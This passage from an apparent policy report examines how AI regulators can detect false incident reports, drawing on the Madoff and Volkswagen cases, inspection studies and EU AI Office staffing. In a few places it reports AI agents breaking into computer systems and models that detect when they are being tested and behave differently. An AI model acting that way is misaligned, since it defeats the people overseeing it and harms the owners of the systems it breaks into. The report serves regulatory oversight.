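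The claim about China needs different evidence, such as payment records, working hours, and servers or methods the group had used before. An analyst with access to classified intelligence could compare these with what her government already knew. Without that access, she might be able to say only that the evidence fits a Chinese group or somebody imitating one.

Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% depends on how it measured work. If Claude carried out 900 steps and a person 100, Claude did 90% of the steps, but the person may still have made most of the decisions that mattered, such as which targets to choose and when to steal the data. An analyst would ask to see the count and might reasonably arrive at another number.

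A regulator also has to consider that a developer can gain from reporting an incident. The developer may lose customers who think its model is dangerous, but it also shows that its monitoring works and that its model is powerful. So the regulator should look for exaggeration as well as omissions.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

An examiner can reconstruct only the incidents she hears about. She can estimate how many others there were by comparing developers' reports with a list of incidents reported by outsiders, such as victims, testing companies, security firms and journalists.

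Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year and outsiders find 10, of which 4 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 incidents, so the developers failed to report at least 6. The overlap also gives a clue to how many incidents nobody found. Developers reported 4 of the outsiders' 10, or 40%. If those 10 are a fair sample of all incidents, the developers' 12 reports are also about 40% of the total:

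Estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Of these 30, 12 would be on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The estimate is unreliable with so few incidents. If only 3 incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, and if 5 were, it would be 24. One wrong match between records lowers the estimate by a fifth, and one missed match raises it by a third. Matching records is also hard. The Irish Times included the Hugging Face break-in among the hacks involving Irregular, although OpenAI had said by mid-August that the incidents involving Irregular were separate from that break-in. Someone working from news reports could easily count two incidents as one.

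The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true. A break-in that takes a website offline is hard for the developer to ignore and easy for outsiders to find, while both may miss a quiet one. Suppose that there were really 44 incidents:

| | True number | Developers report | Outsiders find | On both lists |
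|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Quiet incidents | 36 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The totals in the bottom row are the same as before, so the formula still gives 30, which is 14 too few. Applying it to each row separately gives 8 and 36, which are correct. A statistician can therefore reduce the bias by grouping similar incidents, but she needs security specialists to tell her which ones were conspicuous. She also needs far more incidents than this for a reliable answer.

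Lists also become dependent when people talk to each other. Irregular told all the affected developers about its faulty tests, so any reports they then filed would overlap with Irregular's list. Suppose that 2 of the 4 shared incidents in the example were on the developers' list only because an outsider had told the developers about them. Without those 2, the developers have 10 reports, with 2 on both lists, and the estimate rises from 30 to 10 × 10 / 2 = 50. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Journalists who look only for incidents that companies have kept quiet will find few that are on both lists.

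Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help examiners notice if a developer had told New York something it hadn't told California. It would not give them an independent list of incidents to check the reports against, because developers would have written both states' reports.

### Which investigators a regulator needs

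| Question | Evidence to examine | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | Original logs, stored copies and clock settings | Digital forensic examiner |
| Should staff have acted on an alert? | Other alerts from that week, on-call notes and escalation rules | Security responder |
| Why did earlier warnings have no effect? | Past incidents, staffing, and who had the authority to stop the work | Accident investigator |
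| Who misused the model, and how much did it help? | Account records, victims' logs and intelligence on known groups | Threat-intelligence analyst |
| Who knew what, and when? | Separate interviews, checked against messages and calendars | Interviewer |
| How many incidents are missing? | Matched lists from developers and outsiders | Statistician |

Interviewing takes more skill than people may expect. If an interviewer asks an engineer, "You didn't know it was serious, did you?", he will probably give the answer she suggested. It is better to ask him what he saw first and whom he told, and then to ask his manager the same questions separately. Where their accounts differ, she can look for a message that shows which is right. She also needs a technical colleague with her, or enough technical knowledge of her own, to notice when an answer makes no sense.

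An accident investigator wants an engineer to admit a mistake so that the company can prevent the next one, but the engineer will be less willing to do so if an enforcement lawyer can use the admission against them. A regulator that employs both investigators and lawyers has to decide before the interview how it will use the answers.

Forensic examiners need to arrive early, because repairing a system can destroy evidence. OpenAI reported that it had preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. According to METR, OpenAI also said that the switch to a new copy the next day had erased all the messages on the earlier board. These statements can both be true, because a company can wipe a system and keep a backup. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, but a forensic examiner would have asked for the backup.

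## Do expert inspectors catch more in other industries?

AI regulators are too new to have a record of how many false reports their examiners recognise, but older regulators have one. Official inquiries into some of their worst failures set out who had examined the company, what those people knew and which checks they skipped. Researchers have also compared thousands of routine inspections to find out which inspectors catch more.

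### The check that nobody made on Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a New York securities firm with two businesses. One traded shares on the open market. The other managed money for private clients and for "feeder funds", which collected money from their own investors and passed it on to him. This second business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff claimed that he bought shares in large American companies and limited losses with options, contracts that fix the price of a possible later trade, but he made up the trades on his clients' statements. He confessed in December 2008 and was later sentenced to 150 years in prison.

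Madoff's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), received six substantive complaints about his investment business between 1992 and 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), an account for the US Senate by the SEC's Inspector General. The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations, but none of them established whether he was trading at all.

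The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives the findings of consultants it hired to review the last two examinations of Madoff's firm. A team in Washington started work after a hedge fund manager complained in 2003 that Madoff's returns and trading volume made no sense. A team in New York started after finding e-mails in which another investment firm's staff had worked out that he must be misrepresenting his trades. Neither team's office had significant experience verifying investment returns or account balances.

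The Washington group focused its examination on front-running because that was its area of expertise. In front-running, a broker trades for himself just before carrying out a customer's large order. The hedge fund manager's complaint had not alleged this, though a separate tip had. Nobody asked the SEC staff who examined investment advisers to help, though SEC managers later acknowledged that those colleagues would have known to check the returns and find out who held the assets.

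The New York office at least recognised that it needed an expert. It delayed its examination so that an examiner who was thought to understand options could take part, and the work began eight months after the e-mails had come to light. Madoff then told the team that he no longer used options. The law firm Cooley notes in *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* that the examiners then stopped looking into the subject, although his answer contradicted the e-mails and two magazine articles. Some examiners told the inquiry that "there was no training", according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Members of one team accepted Madoff's claim that he timed the market by "gut feel".

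They needed only a simple check against the records that the Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps of the shares each American brokerage firm holds. The consultants picked 14 large companies and one date, 26 January 2005. Madoff's paperwork for a single feeder fund showed 35,682,300 shares in those companies. The DTC's records for his whole firm showed 90,200, almost 400 times fewer, and most of those probably belonged to his other business.

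The consultants also looked at trading volumes on four days that March. For every stock they checked, on every day, the statements for one fund manager's clients showed between 2 and 12 times as much trading as Madoff's entire firm had reported. Madoff's clients and their auditors could not have made this comparison because, unlike the SEC, they had no legal right to the trading data.

An examiner needs hardly any mathematics to see what is wrong with these numbers. She does need to know that the DTC keeps such records and that Madoff's shares ought to appear in them. SEC staff came close to an outside check at least five times:

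| When | Whom they could have asked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The DTC | Got the DTC's records from Madoff instead |
| December 2003 | The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulator | Drafted a letter but never sent it |
| May 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said handled trades in London | Asked, heard that his new account had no recent transactions, and didn't follow up |
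| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | Asked about his options on one date, heard that he had none, and took no further steps |
| Same investigation | European firms he claimed to trade with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

Madoff himself was astonished that the SEC never checked his trades, the ABA Journal reported.

### How the SEC handled Markopolos's warnings

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, told Congress that he had needed four hours to work out that Madoff was a fraud, according to The Washington Times (2009). He then spent most of a decade trying to get the SEC to investigate. By Kotz's account, the SEC received versions of his complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. The New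 York team's e-mails explained step by step that the options exchange did not handle enough trades to accommodate him, and that it was inconceivable that he could find enough trading partners away from the exchange.

Only the third version led to an investigation. The attorney assigned to it testified that nobody had told her why she was chosen, and that her superior knew she had time. Kotz found that the relatively inexperienced enforcement staff failed to appreciate Markopolos's analysis, doubted it almost immediately, and turned down his offers of more evidence. They focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their own clients enough. A lawyer can answer both questions without finding out whether the trades took place.

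The examinations also did some harm. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, and some of them were reassured. A frontier developer could use a weak review by an AI regulator in the same way.

The SEC afterwards began training more than 300 examination staff to become Certified Fraud Examiners, and ran courses on Ponzi schemes with other regulators. It accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations. Managers were to choose examination teams for their expertise, not just their availability. Examiners were to verify a sample of trades with an outside party whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud. Within three years, half of the examination staff were to hold a relevant professional qualification. Kotz was also considering a rule requiring someone experienced in the subject to read a tip before staff could drop it.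 These changes were sensible responses to what went wrong, but they don't show how much the SEC's detection rate improved.

### How engineers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test because their software detected when they were being tested. In the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance. The software monitored signals such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully when these signals matched the test and cut them back on the road.

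In 2013 a nonprofit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars in ordinary driving. The group expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them around California. Two were Volkswagens. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times. Yet both met the limit when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator.

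This gap did not prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and at the end of 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a software update. The Board's engineers tested updated cars and found they still polluted far too much on the road. When the engineers changed the laboratory test, the cars no longer behaved as they did in the standard one. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted these results, and the Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until one did. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had software designed to cheat the laboratory test.

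The university's engineers had not suspected fraud, but found it because they measured something Volkswagen had not prepared for. The Board's engineers then tested each of the company's excuses until it had none left, which the SEC's examiners had failed to do with Madoff. They could be patient because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell next year's cars.

But regulators with well-equipped laboratories had been approving these cars since the 2009 model year. Their staff knew the standard test well, but that didn't help them catch software written to pass it. The EPA had already dealt with the same trick in trucks. In 1998 it settled with several makers of truck engines that ran cleanly in the test but not on the highway, and West Virginia University helped develop portable equipment for checking trucks on the road. Regulators didn't routinely check cars that way.

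After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other realistic driving conditions, without saying which. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of installing undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and said that the new tests had revealed the problem. California brought a parallel case. The Board has since moved its testing to a much larger laboratory, funded partly by Volkswagen's penalties. Unlike at the SEC, there is some evidence here that the change worked.

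### Which inspectors find more

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often inspectors fail. Suppose 100 companies are committing fraud and a regulator examines each of them five times, with a 50% chance of catching the fraud each time. The regulator will catch about 97 and miss about 3. Investigators who studied only those three would find five failed examinations at each, and might conclude that the examiners were incompetent. Researchers have to look at ordinary inspections, including the successful ones, to learn how much expertise matters.

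Economists' standard model of regulation assumes a single regulator and a fixed gap between what the regulator and the firm know. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) compared this model with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records and found that it fitted badly. Regulators differ from one another, and their own efforts can narrow the gap. For AI, this means a developer's knowledge advantage depends partly on which inspectors the regulator sends.

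It is harder to say whether an inspector who reports more problems is more skilled. The FDA sorts inspections into three classes, and the most severe means the agency thinks regulatory action is warranted. Researchers often treat this class as a sign of serious violations, as in *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026). An inspector might use this class more often than her colleagues because she notices more, is stricter, or visits worse factories.

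The most useful study for deciding whom to hire comes from private auditing. Big brands pay auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked at what made audit teams record more violations. They had nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers to work with, according to a video abstract by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021). Teams recorded fewer violations when they had less experience or less training. They also recorded fewer when they had been to the same supplier before, when all their members were men, and when the supplier was paying for the audit. (A separate experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when somebody else pays the auditor.)

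The same researchers found that auditors with more training in auditing caught significantly more violations than their colleagues, but those with higher academic qualifications did not, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014). An AI regulator could take this as a reason to spend money on training examiners in auditing methods instead of competing for the most decorated researchers. The comparison is limited, though, because an auditor doesn't need a doctorate to notice a locked fire exit or a missing payslip, while even a well-trained auditor may be unable to follow a frontier developer's evaluation report without advanced technical knowledge.

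### When experience makes an inspector worse

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) suggests that inspectors of medical device plants get worse at judging a plant with repeated visits. The study used seven years of FDA data to test whether a plant's inspection result predicted later product recalls. It used a Cox model, which estimates how the risk of a recall changes with each plant's circumstances. The data covered 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants, and 2,863 recalls (DOTmed, 2017).

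An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that the investigator was seeing the plant for the first time in 3,197 of the inspections and had been there before in the other 1,570. In nearly three-quarters of the repeat visits, no other investigator had inspected the plant in between. George Ball, one of the researchers, told Outsourcing-Pharma that results from a first visit were "highly predictive" of recalls, while results from repeat visits were much less so (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever the inspection result.

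The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. This estimate is best taken as rough, because it implies a total of 500 recalls a year, while the study's average is about 409. Preventing 20% of those would mean about 82 fewer recalls.

Ball and his colleagues used recalls because violation counts are ambiguous. If an investigator records fewer violations on her third visit, she may have become complacent, or the plant may have improved. Ball said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are "hard to manipulate". His co-author Enno Siemsen suggested that managers and investigators become familiar with each other, which lets the plant relax its standards.

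Restaurant inspections show a similar pattern. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied Florida's records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. They ruled out the possibility that the restaurants had captured the repeat inspectors, so an inspector can miss more at a familiar site without having become friendlier to its owner.

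These results are compatible with the finding that experienced auditors record more violations. Inspectors seem to catch more violations if they have inspected many different sites, and fewer if they have inspected the same site repeatedly. If a job advertisement asks only for "ten years' experience", applicants with either kind of experience would qualify.

### Knowing where to look

Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a field experiment on inspections with Gujarat's environmental regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network that helped to run it. For some of the plants, the researchers doubled the inspection rate and made sure that the regulator assigned the extra visits at random.

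The extra visits improved plants' compliance only slightly. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the permitted amount.

Duflo and colleagues think the random visits went to the wrong plants. When officials choose for themselves, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those they expect to be the dirtiest may get ten. Using a model of the officials' behaviour, the researchers estimated that inspections the officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials achieved this despite having poor information about each plant's pollution. The model suggests that better monitoring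 would reduce emissions further.

A study of water pollution in California supports the same conclusion. Kang and Silveira (2018), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimated that a uniform penalty policy would lead to more violations, because companies differ in how much they gain by breaking the rules. Officials who know the companies can adjust the penalty for each one.

Although neither study compares skilled officials with unskilled ones, both show that officials' knowledge helps when the law lets them use it. Even an AI regulator that visits every developer will have to choose which claims in a report to check closely.

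### How far to trust these studies

All of the inspection studies leave room for explanations other than expertise:

| Study | What the researchers counted as a result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short and colleagues | Violations that auditors recorded | Trained auditors may be stricter, or may go to worse factories |
| Ball and colleagues | Product recalls | Plants with known problems may be more likely to get the same investigator again |
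| Jin and Lee | Violations that inspectors recorded | A newcomer may write down trivial faults that her predecessor sensibly ignored |
| Duflo and colleagues | Compliance and pollution | The threefold advantage comes from a model, and the experiment didn't test it directly |

Duflo and colleagues have the strongest design, because they chose at random which plants received extra visits. But they varied the number of inspections, not the inspectors' skill. To get firm evidence on skill, a regulator would have to randomly assign trained and untrained inspectors to similar sites, then measure each site's true condition separately. None of the studies here did that. Together they make it likely that training and a fresh eye raise the detection rate, but they don't measure how much an AI regulator would gain by hiring specialists.

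### Lack of skill, or failure to act?

The Madoff case supports different lessons for regulators depending on why the SEC failed. If the SEC lacked skill, it should have hired people who understood trading. But if its staff knew enough and failed to act, hiring experts would have wasted money, because the same managers would have ignored the experts' memos, even if they were better.

There is plenty of evidence for a failure to act. The Washington team knew that NASD had the data and drafted a letter asking for them, but didn't send it. Its members said the reply would have taken too long to review. Managers then moved the team to another project, and it never returned to Madoff. In New York, examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor told them not to, apparently because he feared that the funds would withdraw their money from Madoff and that somebody would sue the examiners.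 Madoff told that team he had no advisory clients, then four, and then "closer to 15", which is suspicious even to someone without financial training.

Corruption does not explain these decisions. Kotz found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff influenced anyone's work on the cases, or that senior officials interfered.

Other mistakes do look like ignorance. Madoff said that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. Anyone who knew those markets would have known that few people trade American shares there at that hour, so he could hardly have traded several hundred thousand shares of each company every day. One New York examiner noted that Madoff's timing was "excellent (buy low & sell high)" and guessed, without any analysis, that he had very good connections in Europe. Enforcement staff made the effort to ask NASD, and learned that Madoff held no options on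 a certain date. This was strong evidence that his strategy was fictitious, but they apparently didn't understand it.

Private firms that considered investing with Madoff saw the same warning signs, and many of them stayed away, even though they had no power to demand information. But their task was easier than the SEC's, because an investor who suspects fraud can put her money elsewhere, whereas the SEC would have had to prove its case. Their success therefore doesn't show that skill alone would have been enough for the SEC.

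The two explanations are hard to separate because skill affects how much work it takes to act. An examiner who doesn't know how to analyse trading data would expect NASD's reply to mean months of work. A specialist would have seen that it was enough to compare one day's holdings in a few stocks, which is roughly what the consultants did. She could also more easily have explained to a nervous supervisor why calling a feeder fund was worth the risk, though she still could not have made the call if he had forbidden it.

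A regulator therefore needs both, and a shortage of one can undo the benefit of the other. In the earlier example of a developer that stood to gain €150 million from a false report, examiners who recognised 60% of false reports raised the expected fine to €180 million. If their managers followed up only three-quarters of the reports the examiners recognised as false, the expected fine would fall to €135 million, and the developer could again expect to profit from lying.

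The California engineers had the skill to see through Volkswagen's excuses, managers who let them keep testing, and the power to hold up the next year's models. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most. The SEC's cheapest reform may have been procedural. The consultants recommended that examiners not leave a substantive question open without giving a sufficient reason or a plan to return to it. An AI regulator could apply the same rule whenever a manager overrules a technical examiner, so that someone has to sign the decision.

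### What carries over to AI

The Madoff case applies best to compute reports, which a regulator can check against cloud and electricity bills in place of the DTC's records. These bills are less exact than the DTC's count of the shares Madoff's firm held in a given company, since an electricity bill doesn't show which model a cluster was training. Safety evaluations often have no outside record to check against, so the regulator has to run its own test.

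Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. A regulator can respond as the EPA did, by varying its tests without warning and looking at how the model behaves in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people who had ordered it. A model may learn to detect tests without anyone at the developer intending it, and examiners may find no instruction to point to. For cars, the law also set a limit for nitrogen oxides in grams per mile, so the university's engineers could say that a car exceeded it 35 times over. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, so two competent examiners can disagree about whether the same result matters.

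The studies of familiarity are hard for an AI regulator to apply. The FDA inspects thousands of plants, so it can send an investigator to a different one. A regulator with five or ten developers to supervise, each with its own software and habits, would lose a lot of knowledge every time it moved an examiner. A factory may also make the same device for years, while a developer may replace its main model and many of its methods between visits. Those changes could keep an examiner alert or make her rely more on the company's explanations. A reasonable compromise would be to pair an examiner who knows the developer with one who has never dealt with it, and to replace one of them at a time. None of the studies here tested this arrangement.

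The lack of settled safety measures also makes it hard to tell whether expert examiners are better. Ball and his colleagues could compare inspectors' judgements with recalls, which happened later and did not depend on the inspectors. An AI regulator could use critical safety incidents in the same way, but there are few of them, and developers themselves report most of them. If a regulator hired specialists and then learned of more incidents, it could not easily tell whether the models had become more dangerous, developers were reporting more honestly, or the examiners were noticing more.

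The regulator could measure its examiners more directly with mock reports, some sound and some containing planted errors. The SEC's consultants recommended similar practical exercises for job applicants, and yearly ones for existing staff. Suppose ten generalists and ten specialists each examine two reports with planted errors. The generalists catch 4 out of 20 and the specialists 12 out of 20. If the groups were equally good, and each report counted as a separate trial, a gap at least this large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time. The regulator would also have to count how many sound reports each group rejected.

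An exercise like this would give an AI regulator its first real estimate of the detection rate. The estimate would probably be too high, because the people who plant the errors can include only the kinds of misreporting they have thought of. Before 2013, for example, an exercise for emissions inspectors might well have included only cars that failed on the rollers.

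## Whom do AI regulators employ today?

Until regulators run exercises like these, outsiders have to judge them mainly by the people they employ. Public information about those people is patchy. "Unknown" in the table below means that an office may have no engineers or may just not publish a list of them.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Leadership | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
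| EU AI Office | About 145 (August 2026), of whom 35 to just over 40 work in the safety unit | Most of the safety unit | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | A career official with a doctorate in neuroscience heads the safety unit | Can demand information and model access, order changes and impose fines |
| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Unknown | Large developers pay for it | Deputy director is a compliance lawyer | Registers developers, receives reports, imposes some fines |
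| New York Attorney General's AI unit | Hiring in November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A lawyer from the same office | Can sue |
| California | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The state's emergency agency receives the reports | Attorney General can sue |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Over 150 (December 2024) | Former frontier-lab researchers from the start | About $80 million (November 2026) | AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was an early adviser | None |
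| US centre (CAISSI) | Unknown | Unknown | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Acting director is a former dean of engineering | Relies on developers' cooperation |

The British and American national bodies are not regulators, but they do much of the technical work that a regulator would need.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has grown quickly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, put its staff at about 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). By May 2025 it had 100 full-time posts and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, Euronews (2025) reported. In early August 2026, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The staff include technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, according to the Commission.

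Only one of the AI Office's six units, AI Safety, concentrates on the most capable models. Figures for its staff range from about 35 to over 40. Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 28 July, Stan reported 36 (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Politico reported 37, according to an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026). AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35 (Dagens PS). On 27 September, the New York Times reported about 40 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

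The Associated Press reported 38 staff on 31 July. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented them as a new team, while WTOP News' version of the story, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), called them "additional" staff. Neither description fits well with the other reports, because the safety unit was already two years old. The 38 were probably its existing staff, so adding them to the 145 would count them twice. Ordinary staff turnover could explain the remaining differences, which are small.

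Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering a question about whether the EU could enforce its rules, prompted by news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. That gave her a reason to mention security specialists first, and the unit may have other experts she didn't mention.

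A team strong in cybersecurity would do some of the unit's work better than the rest. The European Commission has singled out four risks: AI that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; AI cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Of these, security specialists know cyberattacks best. They could also reconstruct many loss-of-control incidents, since the agents involved in 2026 mostly broke into computer systems. But they couldn't judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and it is unknown whether the unit employs a biologist who could.

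Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist the temptation to spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because they make headlines. An agency tends to look for the problems its staff know how to find, so a unit that hires mostly security specialists could end up with this narrow focus without anyone choosing it.

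### The people in charge in Brussels

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the job (MLex, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, describes him as a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and EU funding for technology. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

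Delescluse's background is not necessarily a weakness. The SEC's staff failed to catch Madoff partly because their managers stopped them from making obvious checks, and a manager who knows how to get a decision through the Commission may be more useful than another researcher. But when a developer's scientists contradict his own, he will have to decide whom to believe, and for that he will need senior technical staff whom he trusts and who can explain the dispute to him.

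The Commission doesn't normally name its junior officials, so outsiders know of only a few of these people. Simon Möller, who appeared as a lead on AI safety at a London event with Delescluse, used to work for Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert tested models' safety for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023 and joined the Commission in early 2025, but has since left. The unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. These three brought the kind of knowledge that a compute or evaluation examiner needs. They may not be typical of the unit, because journalists are more likely to notice researchers with well-known employers.

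Transformer also reported that the AI Office hired 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. If all of them took up their posts and stayed, they would have made up about a fifth of the 125 people the office employed in 2025. That share is compatible with the "majority" Virkkunen claimed for the safety unit, since the other units promote AI research and innovation, among other things.

The office also has outside help. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became its lead scientific adviser in the summer of 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports both the office and national authorities, according to Verdict. The Commission took about two years to fill the adviser's post. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* that the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of AI safety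 were still empty more than 100 days after the office began work.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU had access to most of the latest models and that ENISA was among those testing them, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. He didn't say which models were missing. An examiner would want to know, because unreleased models inside laboratories caused several of the 2026 incidents.

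### What the AI Office asked first

In August 2026, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The legal site Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his firm represents AI developers and had dealt with the office directly, but the office may also have sent letters on more than one day.

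Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- The safety requests covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, what independent outsiders had found when they evaluated the models, and how developers monitor the models once they are on the market. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

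Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55. He did not find the letters simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information".

The two sets need different readers. A legal assistant can establish that a company has not published a summary of its training data. Once the company publishes one, someone who has prepared training data has to judge whether anything important is missing. A security engineer could assess the answers about physical and human threats, such as a stolen password or a dishonest employee. For the outside evaluations, the office needs an evaluation scientist who would notice, for example, that the evaluators had tested an early version of the model for only three days.

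Mondaq's summary mentions no questions about training compute. The office may have considered safeguards more urgent, since developers had disclosed several break-ins by their own models that summer. According to Mätzler, the office also expected developers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, which depend largely on compute. None of this shows whether anyone in Brussels has recalculated a developer's compute total.

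Sending good questions is also easier than judging the answers. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement. The newspaper also reported that the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, and that the AI Act generally exempts tests carried out before a model's release. Even excellent investigators might therefore have struggled to show that they had the authority to investigate.

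### How many people would be enough?

Critics of the AI Office often say that it needs 160 or 200 people. The figure of 200 comes from Voss's December 2024 article, first published in Euractiv. He wanted the safety unit (A3) and unit A2 to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He compared this with the 200 people the Commission had promised to enforce its law on online platforms, and with the more than 150 at AISI in Britain, which had no AI law to enforce. In autumn 2026 he was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Politico reported.

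The figure of 160 comes from the think tank Pour Demain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that Pour Demain's report recommended at least that many staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. In Lawfare's account, the 160 would supervise all general-purpose models, including the many that pose no systemic risk. The fair comparison is therefore with everyone at the AI Office who does that work now, and their number is unknown. AI Founders instead compares the 160 with the safety unit's 36 staff, which makes it look as if the office needs more than four times its current staff. Dagens PS reported a third estimate, of over 150.

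A regulator could make a better case for a number by starting from the work. Suppose that a thorough assessment of one model for one of the Commission's four risks takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks, and that an employee works 44 weeks a year. If 30 people in the safety unit did nothing else, they could complete

30 × 44 / 30 = 44 assessments a year

If 25 models a year needed four assessments each, the unit would need about 68 people to do the 100 assessments. Twenty-five is the lowest of Erben and colleagues' projections for the European threshold. With 60 models, the unit would need about 164 people. Staffing depends heavily on the number of models and how many are fully assessed, so a unit with good triage could manage with far fewer people than one that examined everything.

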